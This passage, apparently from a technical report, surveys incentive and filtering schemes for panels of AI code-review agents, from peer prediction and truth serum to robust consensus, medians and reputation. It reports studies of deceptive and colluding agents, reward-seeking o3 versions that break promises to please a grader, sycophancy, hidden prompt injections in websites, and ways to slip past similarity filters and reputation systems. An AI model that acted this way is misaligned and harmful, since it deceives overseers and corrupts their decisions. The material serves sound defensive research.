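At these settings, WALLA can also pay out up to 0.5 more per question than it takes in, and the company has to cover the difference. Some of that money can go to agents that contribute nothing. Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that under Lambert and colleagues' mechanism, a participant could guarantee itself a profit when others disagreed. Under the version of WALLA described here, if two agents with equal wagers say 30% and 99%, a third can report 64.5% and beat their average score by 0.12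 whatever happens. Sealed reports make this harder because the third agent has to guess what the others said. A second version of WALLA prevents this guaranteed gain by comparing each agent with the others' combined prediction instead of their average score.

### How a bee's dance compares with a wager

A scout's dance also works as a weight, but dancing takes time, which limits how much weight one scout can add. Even the bee that danced 162 circuits for the larger box produced only as many circuits as five or six average scouts from the smaller one. By contrast, when an aggregator adds log-odds, a single report of 99.99% offsets about eleven reports of 30%.

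The scout's time resembles the last term of WALLA's payout, *cw*², which an agent loses whether it is right or wrong. By itself, that deduction would only make every agent wager less. WALLA penalizes overconfidence because its payout also compares each agent's score with the others' once the answer is known. A swarm can't make that comparison, because it moves into one site and never finds out how it would have fared in the others.

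## Rewarding honesty when the truth cannot be checked

When a company blocks a code change, it may never learn whether the change was safe. Other questions have no outcome to check, such as whether a summary is fair or a design will be easy to maintain. A scoring rule can't help in these cases, because the company has only the agents' reports. *Peer prediction* is a family of rules that use only those reports, rewarding each agent according to how its report relates statistically to the others. Such rules can reward honesty most when agents err independently, but when agents share a bias, the rules can reward that bias more than honesty.

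### Predicting what a peer will report

The simplest rule rewards an agent whenever it agrees with a colleague. Suppose one change in twenty is unsafe, and every agent judges 80% of both safe and unsafe changes correctly. An agent that thinks it has found a bug should put the chance that the change is unsafe at only 17%, because safe changes are so common that most alarms are false. It should then expect a colleague to answer "safe" 70% of the time, so it maximizes its expected reward by answering "safe" too and not reporting the bug.

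In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a method that avoids this. The aggregator turns each report into a forecast of what a randomly chosen peer will report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a report of "unsafe" becomes a forecast that the peer has a 30% chance of reporting "unsafe", and a report of "safe" becomes a forecast of 21%. An agent that has found a bug believes the 30% figure, so it expects a better score if it reports "unsafe", even though the peer will probably report "safe".

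The incentive to be honest is weak in this case, because hiding the bug raises the agent's expected penalty under squared error only from 0.212 to 0.221. The aggregator also has to know the base rate and the agents' accuracy to work out the forecasts, and the agents have to hold the same beliefs about both. Economists call these shared beliefs a *common prior*.

Even then, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. Koren (2026) points out in *Theorist Toolbox* that agents can do at least as well in equilibria where their reports carry no information. If all the agents in the example answer "safe" to everything, no agent gains by being the first to report a bug, and each is charged 0.04 per question, compared with an average of 0.18 when all are honest.

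Koren also describes a scheme for honest grading, drafted by AI agents, that failed for a simpler reason. It compared each grader's marks with a figure designed to be independent of anything that grader had seen, so a grader who gave everyone the same mark would have done at least as well as an honest one. A reviewing agent rejected the scheme.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, still relies on a common prior, but the aggregator no longer has to know it. Each agent gives its own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use this version of the score for an agent that gave answer *k*:

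$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here *x̄* is the share of agents that gave an answer, *ȳ* is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, and *y* is the agent's own prediction. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second term penalises the agent for predicting the shares badly.

The first term favours honesty because an agent's own finding is evidence about what the others found. An agent that has found a bug expects more bug reports than its colleagues do, so it expects them to underestimate how common "unsafe" will be. The table shows the first term for a large group of honest agents, with the same base rate and accuracy as before:

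| The change is | Share answering "unsafe" | Group's prediction of that share | Pay for "unsafe" | Pay for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80% | 28% | +1.04 | −1.27 |
| Safe | 20% | 22% | −0.11 | +0.04 |

The agent that found a bug gives the first row a 17% chance. It expects to gain 0.09 on average by reporting the bug and to lose 0.19 by hiding it.

Nine agents may be too few for this to work. Prelec's proof is for large groups, and the size needed depends on the prior, which the aggregator doesn't know. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version in 2012 that works with as few as three agents on yes-or-no questions. Truth serum also can't distinguish a group where every agent is honest from one where every agent reports the opposite of what it believes, because both groups produce the same statistics.

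### Comparing agreement across questions

A panel that reviews code answers the same kind of question again and again. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this to separate informative agreement from empty agreement. Their rule pays two agents for agreeing on the same question and subtracts how often their answers to different questions agree. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use a version in which agent *i*'s score against agent *j* on question *k* is

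$$\mathbb{1}[r_{ik}=r_{jk}] - \mathbb{1}[r_{i\ell}=r_{jm}]$$

where *r* is a report, *k*, *ℓ* and *m* are three different questions, and each bracket counts 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't. When the agents' errors are independent, the expected score is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j$$

Here *π* is the share of questions whose true answer is yes. An agent's informativeness, *η*, is how often it answers yes when the truth is yes, minus how often it answers yes when the truth is no. An agent that is right 80% of the time in both cases has an *η* of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

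For two such agents on evenly split questions, the rule gives these results:

| How the two agents answer | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reports the opposite of its finding | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
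| Both report the opposite of their findings | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both copy the same irrelevant, evenly split cue | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes the reward for always saying yes, which was the weakness of the 2005 method. Agents can still coordinate on something that varies from question to question. For example, two agents that answer "unsafe" whenever a change has an odd number of lines earn nearly three times as much as two honest reviewers, even though their reports are worthless.

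The score is also noisy, because each question contributes −1, 0 or 1. If half the changes are unsafe, a company that compares an agent with a single honest peer needs about 120 questions to tell whether the agent is honest or guessing. If only one change in twenty is unsafe, two honest agents average only 0.034 per question, and the company needs roughly 25 times as many questions.

### When a shared bias pays better than honesty

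Agents can earn the higher score without coordinating beforehand. If two sincere agents are each right 80% of the time but make exactly the same mistakes, their reports always match and they earn 0.50 each. The formula above doesn't apply because their errors aren't independent.

This can penalise the best reviewer on a panel. Suppose eight agents rely on the comment that describes each code change and are right 80% of the time. The ninth runs the code and is right 95% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the comments, it scores 0.27 on average, while each of the others scores 0.47. A company that trained its agents on these scores would teach them to read the comments and stop running the code.

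Language models do share cues of this kind. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Two honest agents who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers have a kappa of 0.36. A peer score would therefore reward such a shared reaction to random characters nearly as much as reasonably accurate work.

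Occasional checks against the truth can break up collusion if the rewards and penalties are large enough. Suppose the company thoroughly investigates 5% of changes, pays an agent *v* for each right answer on those and charges it *v* for each wrong one. An honest agent gains an average of 0.6*v* on each checked question, while one that copies an irrelevant cue gains nothing on average. But an agent that gives up the cue while its partner keeps using it loses 0.50 in peer score on every question. Honesty therefore earns more only if *v* exceeds 0.50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6), or about 17. If the shared cue is right 80% of the time, these checks give an equally accurate agent no reason to abandon it.

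### Scoring written answers with a small model

Counting matches works for yes-or-no answers but not for written reports, which rarely match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replaced matching with prediction. A language model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer *Aₜ* twice, with and without having read another agent's answer *Aₛ*. The agent that wrote *Aₛ* earns

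$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

For example, if reading the agent's answer raises the probability of a short peer answer from 2% to 5%, the agent earns 0.92. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of agents and averages the results, so nine agents and one expert require 81 comparisons per question.

The idea is that a well-informed answer helps to predict a badly informed one more than the reverse. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the agents and experts share a prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. When priors differ, the result holds approximately if there are many agents and experts drawn from the same population. Neither proof covers collusion.

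They then tested whether the score could repair a model trained to deceive. Training Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. They had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from 85 subjects, and an expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. This training never used the correct answers.

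For comparison, Qiu and colleagues had a model judge the quality of each answer directly and trained on its verdicts. Even a judge with 7 billion parameters gave worse results than the tiny expert. When judges faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, they identified honest answers less reliably than guessing. Peer scores still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on what it reads because it can't solve the question alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

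Smaller experts aren't always better, however. In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. When that model was Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 78.5% of questions. The figure was 44.3%, below chance, for an expert with 3 billion parameters, and 74.1% for one with 7 billion.

Detecting deception also differs from finding the right answer. Qiu and colleagues found that scores from the best peer-prediction expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. For peer scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so higher scores tended to go with wrong answers. Averaged by subject area, the correlation between peer score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues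 recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. A company reviewing code should do this before using the scores, since it can't assume that they will track accuracy as well in code as in mathematics.

The training experiment also had an honest majority, three copies out of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive agents outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest agents still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A company that suspects most of its panel is compromised can't rely on peer scores to check.

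### Rewarding judges and outside sources

Peer scores can also go to agents that judge another model's work. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, one model writes an answer and several different models label it correct or incorrect. The system splits the questions into two halves. For each pair of judges and each half, it counts how often both said "correct" (*a*), how often both said "incorrect" (*d*), and how often they disagreed in each direction (*b* and *c*). It then computes

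$$ad - bc$$

for each half and pays the product of the two results. Take 100 evenly split questions in each half and two independent judges who are right 80% of the time. On average they both say "correct" on 34 questions, both say "incorrect" on 34 and disagree on 32, so each half is worth 34² − 16² = 900. A judge that always says "correct" makes the result zero. Two judges copying the same evenly split cue get 50², or 2,500.

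Chen and colleagues prove that a judge earns the highest reward by reporting honestly, whatever the other judges do. The proof covers only how a judge reports its own private verdict, so it doesn't rule out judges relying on the shared cue. On benchmarks of school, university and postgraduate questions, their system improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods without fine-tuning any model.

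The system adjusts the judges' labels over repeated rounds but keeps them close to a reference policy, such as truthful reporting. This helps keep the judges from drifting into uninformative agreement. It also means much of the honesty may have been there from the start, so the results don't show that rewards would make a judge honest if it began by lying.

Jiang and colleagues apply peer scores to websites whose text an AI system combines into a summary. A website can try to hijack the summary, for instance by hiding instructions to the system in its text. In their example, a user asks what to do in Paris. Three sources warn of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and tell the system to suppress other information.

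To score one source, the system drafts a summary from all the others and breaks it into separate claims. It then checks whether each source supports, contradicts or ignores each claim, applies the rule that compares agreement across questions, and writes the final summary only from sources that score above a threshold. Because the claims used to judge a source don't come from its own text, the source can't fill the test with easy ones. Ignoring claims also lowers a source's expected score, which halves if the source takes a position on half as many claims.

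In experiments, this made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate than majority-style methods did. The guarantee assumes that sources are informative on average and that they err independently once the truth of a claim is fixed. If several websites copied the same false press release, their errors would not be independent, and the websites would corroborate one another.

The design would suit a code-reviewing panel whose agents write long reports. The company could break the reports into claims such as "the new function fails on an empty file" and score each agent on claims drawn from the other reports. But an agent that alone found a serious bug would get no credit for it, because no other report would contain the claim. The threshold might exclude that agent, so the company should investigate unusual findings before it discards a low-scoring report.

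### What happened when models took truth serum

Prelec designed truth serum for people who might distort their answers. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, asked whether the same calculation helps to combine answers from language models. When four models judged 871 code-review items, every variant of truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, a statistically significant gap. Another 150 general questions showed the same pattern. Liu used the score only to combine answers, not to train the models, so the result is evidence against using truth serum to combine answers but doesn't show whether it can make agents more honest.

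Truth serum's calibration error was 21% to 32% lower than majority vote's. Liu attributes this to the calculation pulling extreme estimates toward the middle, which reduces overconfidence but loses some correct answers. Majority vote is also a weak baseline for calibration. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) shows that under fairly general assumptions, a weighted majority vote can be perfectly calibrated only if the annotators are always right. Before adopting truth serum for calibration, a company with past records should compare it with a correction based on those records.

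A simpler method related to truth serum picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the group predicted. This works when a minority knows the truth and knows that the majority will get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that this is rarely true of language models, which were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth. On a small set of very hard yes-or-no questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other question sets, the opposite answer did no better than chance.

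An earlier study, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), found that surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Whether such answers are more or less truthful may therefore depend on the kind of question.

Mytsyk and colleagues used truth serum as a training reward to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user. For each true-or-false question, a 3-billion-parameter model produced 64 answers, each with a prediction of how others would answer, and training favoured the answers with higher scores. Before training, the model changed 23% of its answers when a user stated an opinion. Afterwards it changed 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

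Truth serum may not have worked for the reasons given in the theory. Rewarding only the predictions, which gives no direct incentive to choose one answer over another, reduced sycophancy nearly as much. Rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer to every question. Witkowski and Parkes's version, which has a stronger honesty guarantee for small groups, produced no significant improvement, while a third rule with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as truth serum. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from rewarding rarer answers more, but acknowledge that differences in noise could also explain the pattern.

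The benefit also depended on the model, and three of the four others they trained showed little change on the same questions. Training used about 80 times as much computing as two methods that reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but needed correct answers. Since all 64 answers came from one model, the reward could only push it toward what it already believed. If the model is wrong about a function, truth serum will reward it for repeating the mistake consistently under pressure.

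### Agents whose aims are unknown

Most of these rules assume that an agent wants only the score. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) drop that assumption and ask what a designer can achieve without knowing what each agent wants or can do. The designer asks each agent to report its *type* (its aims, abilities and beliefs), then tells it how to act. The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agents' reports.

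Their smallest example, adapted to code review, has two agents checking a change that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the change is safe, neither agent finds a bug, and if it is unsafe, exactly one of them does, with each equally likely to be the one. Both agents want the change merged regardless, while the company wants to merge it only if it is safe.

An agent that found nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. An agent that found a bug is certain that the other found nothing. A quadratic score compares these beliefs with what the other agent reports:

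| What the agent found | Expected score if honest | Expected score if it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| A bug | 1 | 7/9 |

An honest report scores 2/9 more than a lie in both cases. The reward also subtracts the agent's private gain from a merge and imposes an infinite penalty if the agent disobeys. When different types want different things, the designer multiplies the score by a stake large enough to outweigh any remaining gain from lying. If a lie could gain an agent at most one unit, a stake of 4.5 is enough here, because 4.5 × 2/9 = 1.

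With these tools the designer can get agents to carry out any plan they are able to follow, whatever their aims. The result depends on strong assumptions, and Bergemann and colleagues present it as a benchmark. The designer has to know what every possible type believes about the others, and no two types can have the same beliefs. The second condition is hard to meet in the case that matters most, because a loyal agent and an attacker's agent that have both found the same bug may expect the same reports from their colleagues. The designer then can't use peer scores to tell them apart. Honesty is also only an equilibrium in this design, so an agent that expects the others to lie may have no reason to tell the truth.

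The design also assumes that rewards are free and unlimited. A developer can set a reward to any number, but a larger number doesn't always have a larger effect. In the training method Mytsyk and colleagues used, multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same factor changes nothing, because the method depends only on how they compare with one another. Raising the peer score relative to other rewards does affect training, but it is less clear how large an increase would outweigh an aim the model already has.

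In Bergemann and colleagues' method, the designer has to know the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues' method is easier to apply because the expert model supplies them, but it does not guarantee honest reports from agents that have something to gain besides the score.

### Whether a reward reaches the model

All of this theory describes an agent that holds beliefs, anticipates its payment and chooses the report that pays best. Liu objects that language models aren't strategic and that the confidence they state is sampled text with no coherent belief behind it. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the models' probabilities. Bergemann and colleagues reply that a designer needs only coherent behaviour, which economists can describe as if the agent had preferences. The company can use its test with varied rewards to check whether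 a particular model behaves coherently enough.

A score calculated after a review does not by itself affect a model whose training is finished. The model can't use the reward, and it usually starts the next review with no memory of the last score. Describing the reward in the instructions may influence the model, as the threat of failure may have done in Kouremetis's security tests.

Peer scores can also influence whoever controls the agent. Jiang and colleagues' system rewards website owners who want readers with a place in the summary. Those owners can respond to incentives even if no language model does. A company that buys reviews from outside suppliers could similarly send more work to the suppliers whose agents score well.

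Developers can change a model's behaviour more directly by training it on the score, but the model may then learn to pursue the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to its supervisor.

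| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat for reward. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

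These results weaken the objection that models don't respond to incentives. The late version of o3 behaves much like the strategic agent in the theory, and a peer score could keep such an agent honest wherever honesty earns the highest score. The same agent would switch to a shared cue if it discovered that the cue earned 0.50 and honesty 0.18. It might also stop being honest in work that nobody scores, since Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that pursues its grader's approval may behave unpredictably when there is no grader.

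Højmark and colleagues didn't use peer scores, and the experiments that did used small models. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model had little chance to find weaknesses in the score. Mytsyk and colleagues' model could try new answers throughout training, and when they removed the reward for accurate predictions, it ended up giving the same answer every time. A developer who trains agents on a peer score should therefore set aside questions with known answers, never reward the agents on them, and stop training if the peer score keeps rising while accuracy on those questions falls.

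## Checking reports and filtering out bad ones

Even when a company rewards honesty well, some of its agents' reports will be wrong, and an agent working for an attacker may not respond to the rewards. The company needs to find bad reports before they affect the decision.

Scouts check a report by flying to the site themselves, which stops one scout's misjudgement from spreading, as Seeley and his colleagues explain in American Scientist. Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, recorded every dance on three swarms of individually tagged bees. The scouts advertised 29 sites, and 21 of them attracted no more than three dancers each. Inspection probably explains only part of this, since scouts also shorten their dances after every visit. Inspection also takes effort, since the sites were on average about two kilometres away and a bee had to fly about four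 kilometres to check a single report.

AI agents can check a report with less effort than bees can, by opening the file or running the code. Like bees, they should judge a report by its content and ignore how sure its sender claims to be.

### Trusting confidence or checking the answer

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, took the opposite approach with a method called CP-WBFT. Each agent first compares its confidence with that of the agents it receives messages from, and adopts the answer of one that is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. If eight code reviewers answer "unsafe" at 95% confidence and a ninth answers "safe" at 100%, all eight switch to "safe" and the company merges the change.

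Zheng and colleagues reported good results even when six of seven agents were bad, but the bad agents just ran a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4o-mini, and weren't trying to deceive anyone. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. When every agent could receive messages from every other, groups that relied on stated confidence were right on nine of the ten mathematics questions but only three of the ten safety questions.

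A second version used a small classifier to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, and it was right on all ten questions in both tasks. An agent can't raise that estimate just by writing a bigger number. But the company needs access to the model's internals, which it usually doesn't have with an outside supplier's agent.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when an agent exaggerates. They compared CP-WBFT, which uses stated confidence, with their own method, *Self-Anchored Consensus* (SAC), in which agents score the reports they receive. In SAC, each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. Before scoring each answer it receives, it solves the problem itself. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a set number *F*. It then reads the remaining answers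 with their scores and keeps or revises its own. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

For example, suppose *F* is 3 and an agent rates its own answer 0.8 and the others 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It discards the three lowest-rated answers.

In the main tests, four of the seven agents used a strong model, two used a weak one, and the seventh was an adversary that always claimed full confidence. The strong and weak models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 for mathematics, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o for commonsense questions. Lee and colleagues also ran a larger test with small open models, and one with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. The table shows how often the majority of honest agents was right at the end, when every agent could hear every other:

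| Test | Strong agents' accuracy at the start | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 83–85% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 500 mathematics problems, open models | 68% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

In the first three tests, one agent's false claim of certainty was enough to make CP-WBFT fail. There were only 30 commonsense questions, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 6% to 35% for CP-WBFT and 65% to 94% for SAC. SAC was clearly better, but by an uncertain margin.

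In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, a plain vote on the agents' first answers would have beaten SAC. All four honest agents solved every problem before they exchanged anything, so the vote would have been right every time. After six rounds of SAC, the honest majority was right 93.3% of the time, so the exchange lowered accuracy even with the filter. With the open models, the honest majority finished above the strong agents' starting accuracy, but the comparison doesn't include a plain vote, which might have done as well. This is another reason to keep the agents' sealed first reports.

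The adversaries were also fairly easy to catch. They sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, which an agent that solves the problem itself will usually reject. A capable liar would send a plausible solution with one wrong step, which Lee and colleagues did not test. SAC also needs many more model calls than a plain vote. With seven agents, it makes 91 calls over six rounds, compared with seven for the vote.

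### Who needs to hear from whom

When agents can message only some of the others, discarding reports can split the panel, because a group of agents might discard every report from outside and go on agreeing among themselves. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that hears from *F* + 1 or more agents outside its group. That agent can then discard *F* reports and still have at least one from outside. If every agent can hear every other, seven agents meet this requirement with *F* up to 3, and nine with *F* up to 4.

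The condition keeps information moving but doesn't make the agents' scores correct. An agent discards only reports that score below its own answer, so an unsure agent discards little. If it gives its own answer 0.2 and a false report 0.3, it keeps the false report. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong even when surrounded by reliable agents.

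### Filtering by similarity

Filtering out reports that differ from the rest takes less computation. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, do this with a rule called SecMAS. It converts each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares every pair, and selects the report most similar to a sufficiently large share of the others. The rule works somewhat like a median for text and requires an honest majority.

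To test SecMAS, Wang and colleagues built an attacker that drafts false reports, tries them on its own copy of the aggregator and rewrites the ones that fail. Some drafts contain open instructions to the aggregator, while others hide the wrong answer in plausible reasoning. In some tests, the attack succeeded every time against existing rules. SecMAS withstood all the attacks they tried, including versions designed to beat it.

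*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) found that such filters can fail badly. The attackers gave the same verdict as the honest agents and corrupted only the reasoning. The filter accepted reports within a distance of 0.65 from a central one, and about 90% of the subtler attacks fell within that range. Honest reports varied widely, with a tenth lying more than 0.99 from the centre of the honest group, so a stricter filter would have rejected many of them along with the corrupted ones.

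The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' attackers had to change the answer, which made their reports less like the honest ones, whereas the attackers Xu and colleagues studied did not have to. A similarity filter may therefore catch an agent that calls an unsafe change safe but miss one that gives the right verdict for invented reasons. False reasons still matter if a developer relies on them to fix the code.

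Xu and colleagues found that when they required agents to report in a tighter format, honest reports became about twenty times less spread out, while the attacks stayed as far away as before. A code-reviewing panel could use separate fields for the verdict, file, line and test result. They also found that a simple comparison of wording worked better than the trained model that measured meaning. With both set to reject 5% of honest reports, the wording comparison caught 38% to 80% of attacks, and the trained model caught 0% to 8%.

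They also found a way to cheat their own system. Eight honest agents split five to three, and two attackers joined the smaller side to make a tie. The published tie-breaking rule favoured that side, so its answer passed every check even though two of its five supporters were attackers. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the problem.

A similarity filter, like the median and peer scores, can penalise an honest specialist that saw something the others did not, as *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out. A company should therefore use the filter and peer scores only to choose which reports to inspect.

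### Medians and trimmed means

A company can limit the damage from false numerical reports without identifying the liars. A *trimmed mean* drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The median drops all but the middle of the ranked reports.

Suppose nine honest agents would put the chance that a change is unsafe at 30%, 35%, 40% and so on up to 70%. An attacker takes over the agents with the highest estimates and has them all report 0%:

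| Agents reporting 0% | Mean | Mean after dropping two from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 22% | 21% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 13% | 0% |

Statisticians call the share of bad values that makes a rule fail completely its *breakdown point*. One bad value can ruin an ordinary mean if it can be arbitrarily extreme, but with nine probabilities it can shift the mean by at most 11 percentage points. According to *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*, a trimmed mean fails when the bad values outnumber those dropped from one end. In the table, dropping two values from each end protects against two liars, but with four liars the result is slightly worse than the ordinary mean. The median withstands four liars out of nine. Its breakdown point of one half is the highest possible for any rule of this general type, according to *Robust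 machine learning by median-of-means* (2017).

Holding up means only that the result stays within the range of the honest reports. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which takes the median score of five AI judges of medical advice, makes a stronger claim, that with up to two bad judges, the result equals the median of the three reliable ones. That is true if one bad score is too high and the other too low, but not if both err in the same direction. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and both bad judges give 1.0, the median of all five is 0.5 instead of 0.2. Liars can shift the result further when the honest agents' reports are more spread out.

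The median of yes-or-no reports is the majority vote, so using the median adds no protection for such reports. A group of nine agents can then tolerate four liars only if all five honest agents are right. Agents that must agree among themselves without a trusted script tolerate even fewer liars, which affects the choice of quorum.

A company can also give some agents more weight in the median. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) notes that bad reports can't move a weighted median arbitrarily far as long as they carry less than half of the total weight. So the number of liars matters less than how much weight they can acquire. They can acquire it immediately if weight depends on stated confidence, but if it depends on past accuracy, they first have to build a record of accurate reports.

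### Reputation and the agent that waits

Past accuracy helps tell good agents from poor ones, but an agent can build up a good record to exploit it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents looking for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents find the right answer, (3, −1). The other three, which have excellent records, submit (3, 1), and they win if their records carry more weight than those of the honest seven combined.

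One common rule, Beta reputation, estimates an agent's reliability from *s* good reports and *f* bad ones as

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

An agent with 98 good reports and no bad ones has a score of 99%. If the company then catches it in a lie, the score falls only to 98%. The company would have to catch it in 42 lies before the score dropped below 70%.

A company can react faster by giving old reports less weight. If it reduces both counts by 10% before adding each new report, the same agent's score starts at about 92% and drops below 70% after three detected lies. But the company then judges each agent on roughly its last ten reports, so honest agents' scores will rise and fall with luck. This method also doesn't prevent the first lie, and an attacker may need only one.

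MiniRep therefore assesses each agent's current answer as well as its record. It measures how well the answer agrees with the others, uses a small language model to judge whether it seems correct, and uses a separate classifier to look for signs of manipulation. An agent with a suspicious answer loses weight, however good its record is. MiniRep also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so an attacker can't gain influence just by adding copies.

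Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, including agents that behaved well at first and agents that changed one arithmetic operation in an otherwise honest solution. On mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 61.95% of the time under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Without attackers, it was right 66.75% of the time on mathematics problems, 7.5 percentage points better than the best alternative, but its results on other tasks were mixed.

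MiniRep assumes that the company knows which model each agent runs, but a dishonest supplier could lie about this. It also updates reputations from its own assessments, without checking them against the right answer. An agent that correctly disagrees with a mistaken majority can therefore lose influence over future decisions.

Evidence about longer deceptions is scarce. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Until such tests exist, a company can weight reports on routine changes by the sender's record, but it should check the content of any report that could lead to serious harm, whoever sent it.

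### How large a penalty spot checks need

Checking every report thoroughly may cost more than the panel saves. A company can instead check a random fraction *c* of them and penalise any lie it finds. Suppose a successful lie gains the agent *g*, while a caught lie gains nothing and costs a penalty *P*. If checking a lie always reveals it, the agent expects to gain

$$(1-c)\,g - cP$$

from lying. This is negative, and the lie doesn't pay, when

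$$P > \frac{g(1-c)}{c}$$

| Share of reports checked | Penalty must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | the gain from the lie |
| 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |

Real checks make mistakes. If a check catches a share *d* of lies and wrongly condemns a share *e* of honest reports, honesty pays better than lying only when

$$P > \frac{g(1-cd)}{c(d-e)}$$

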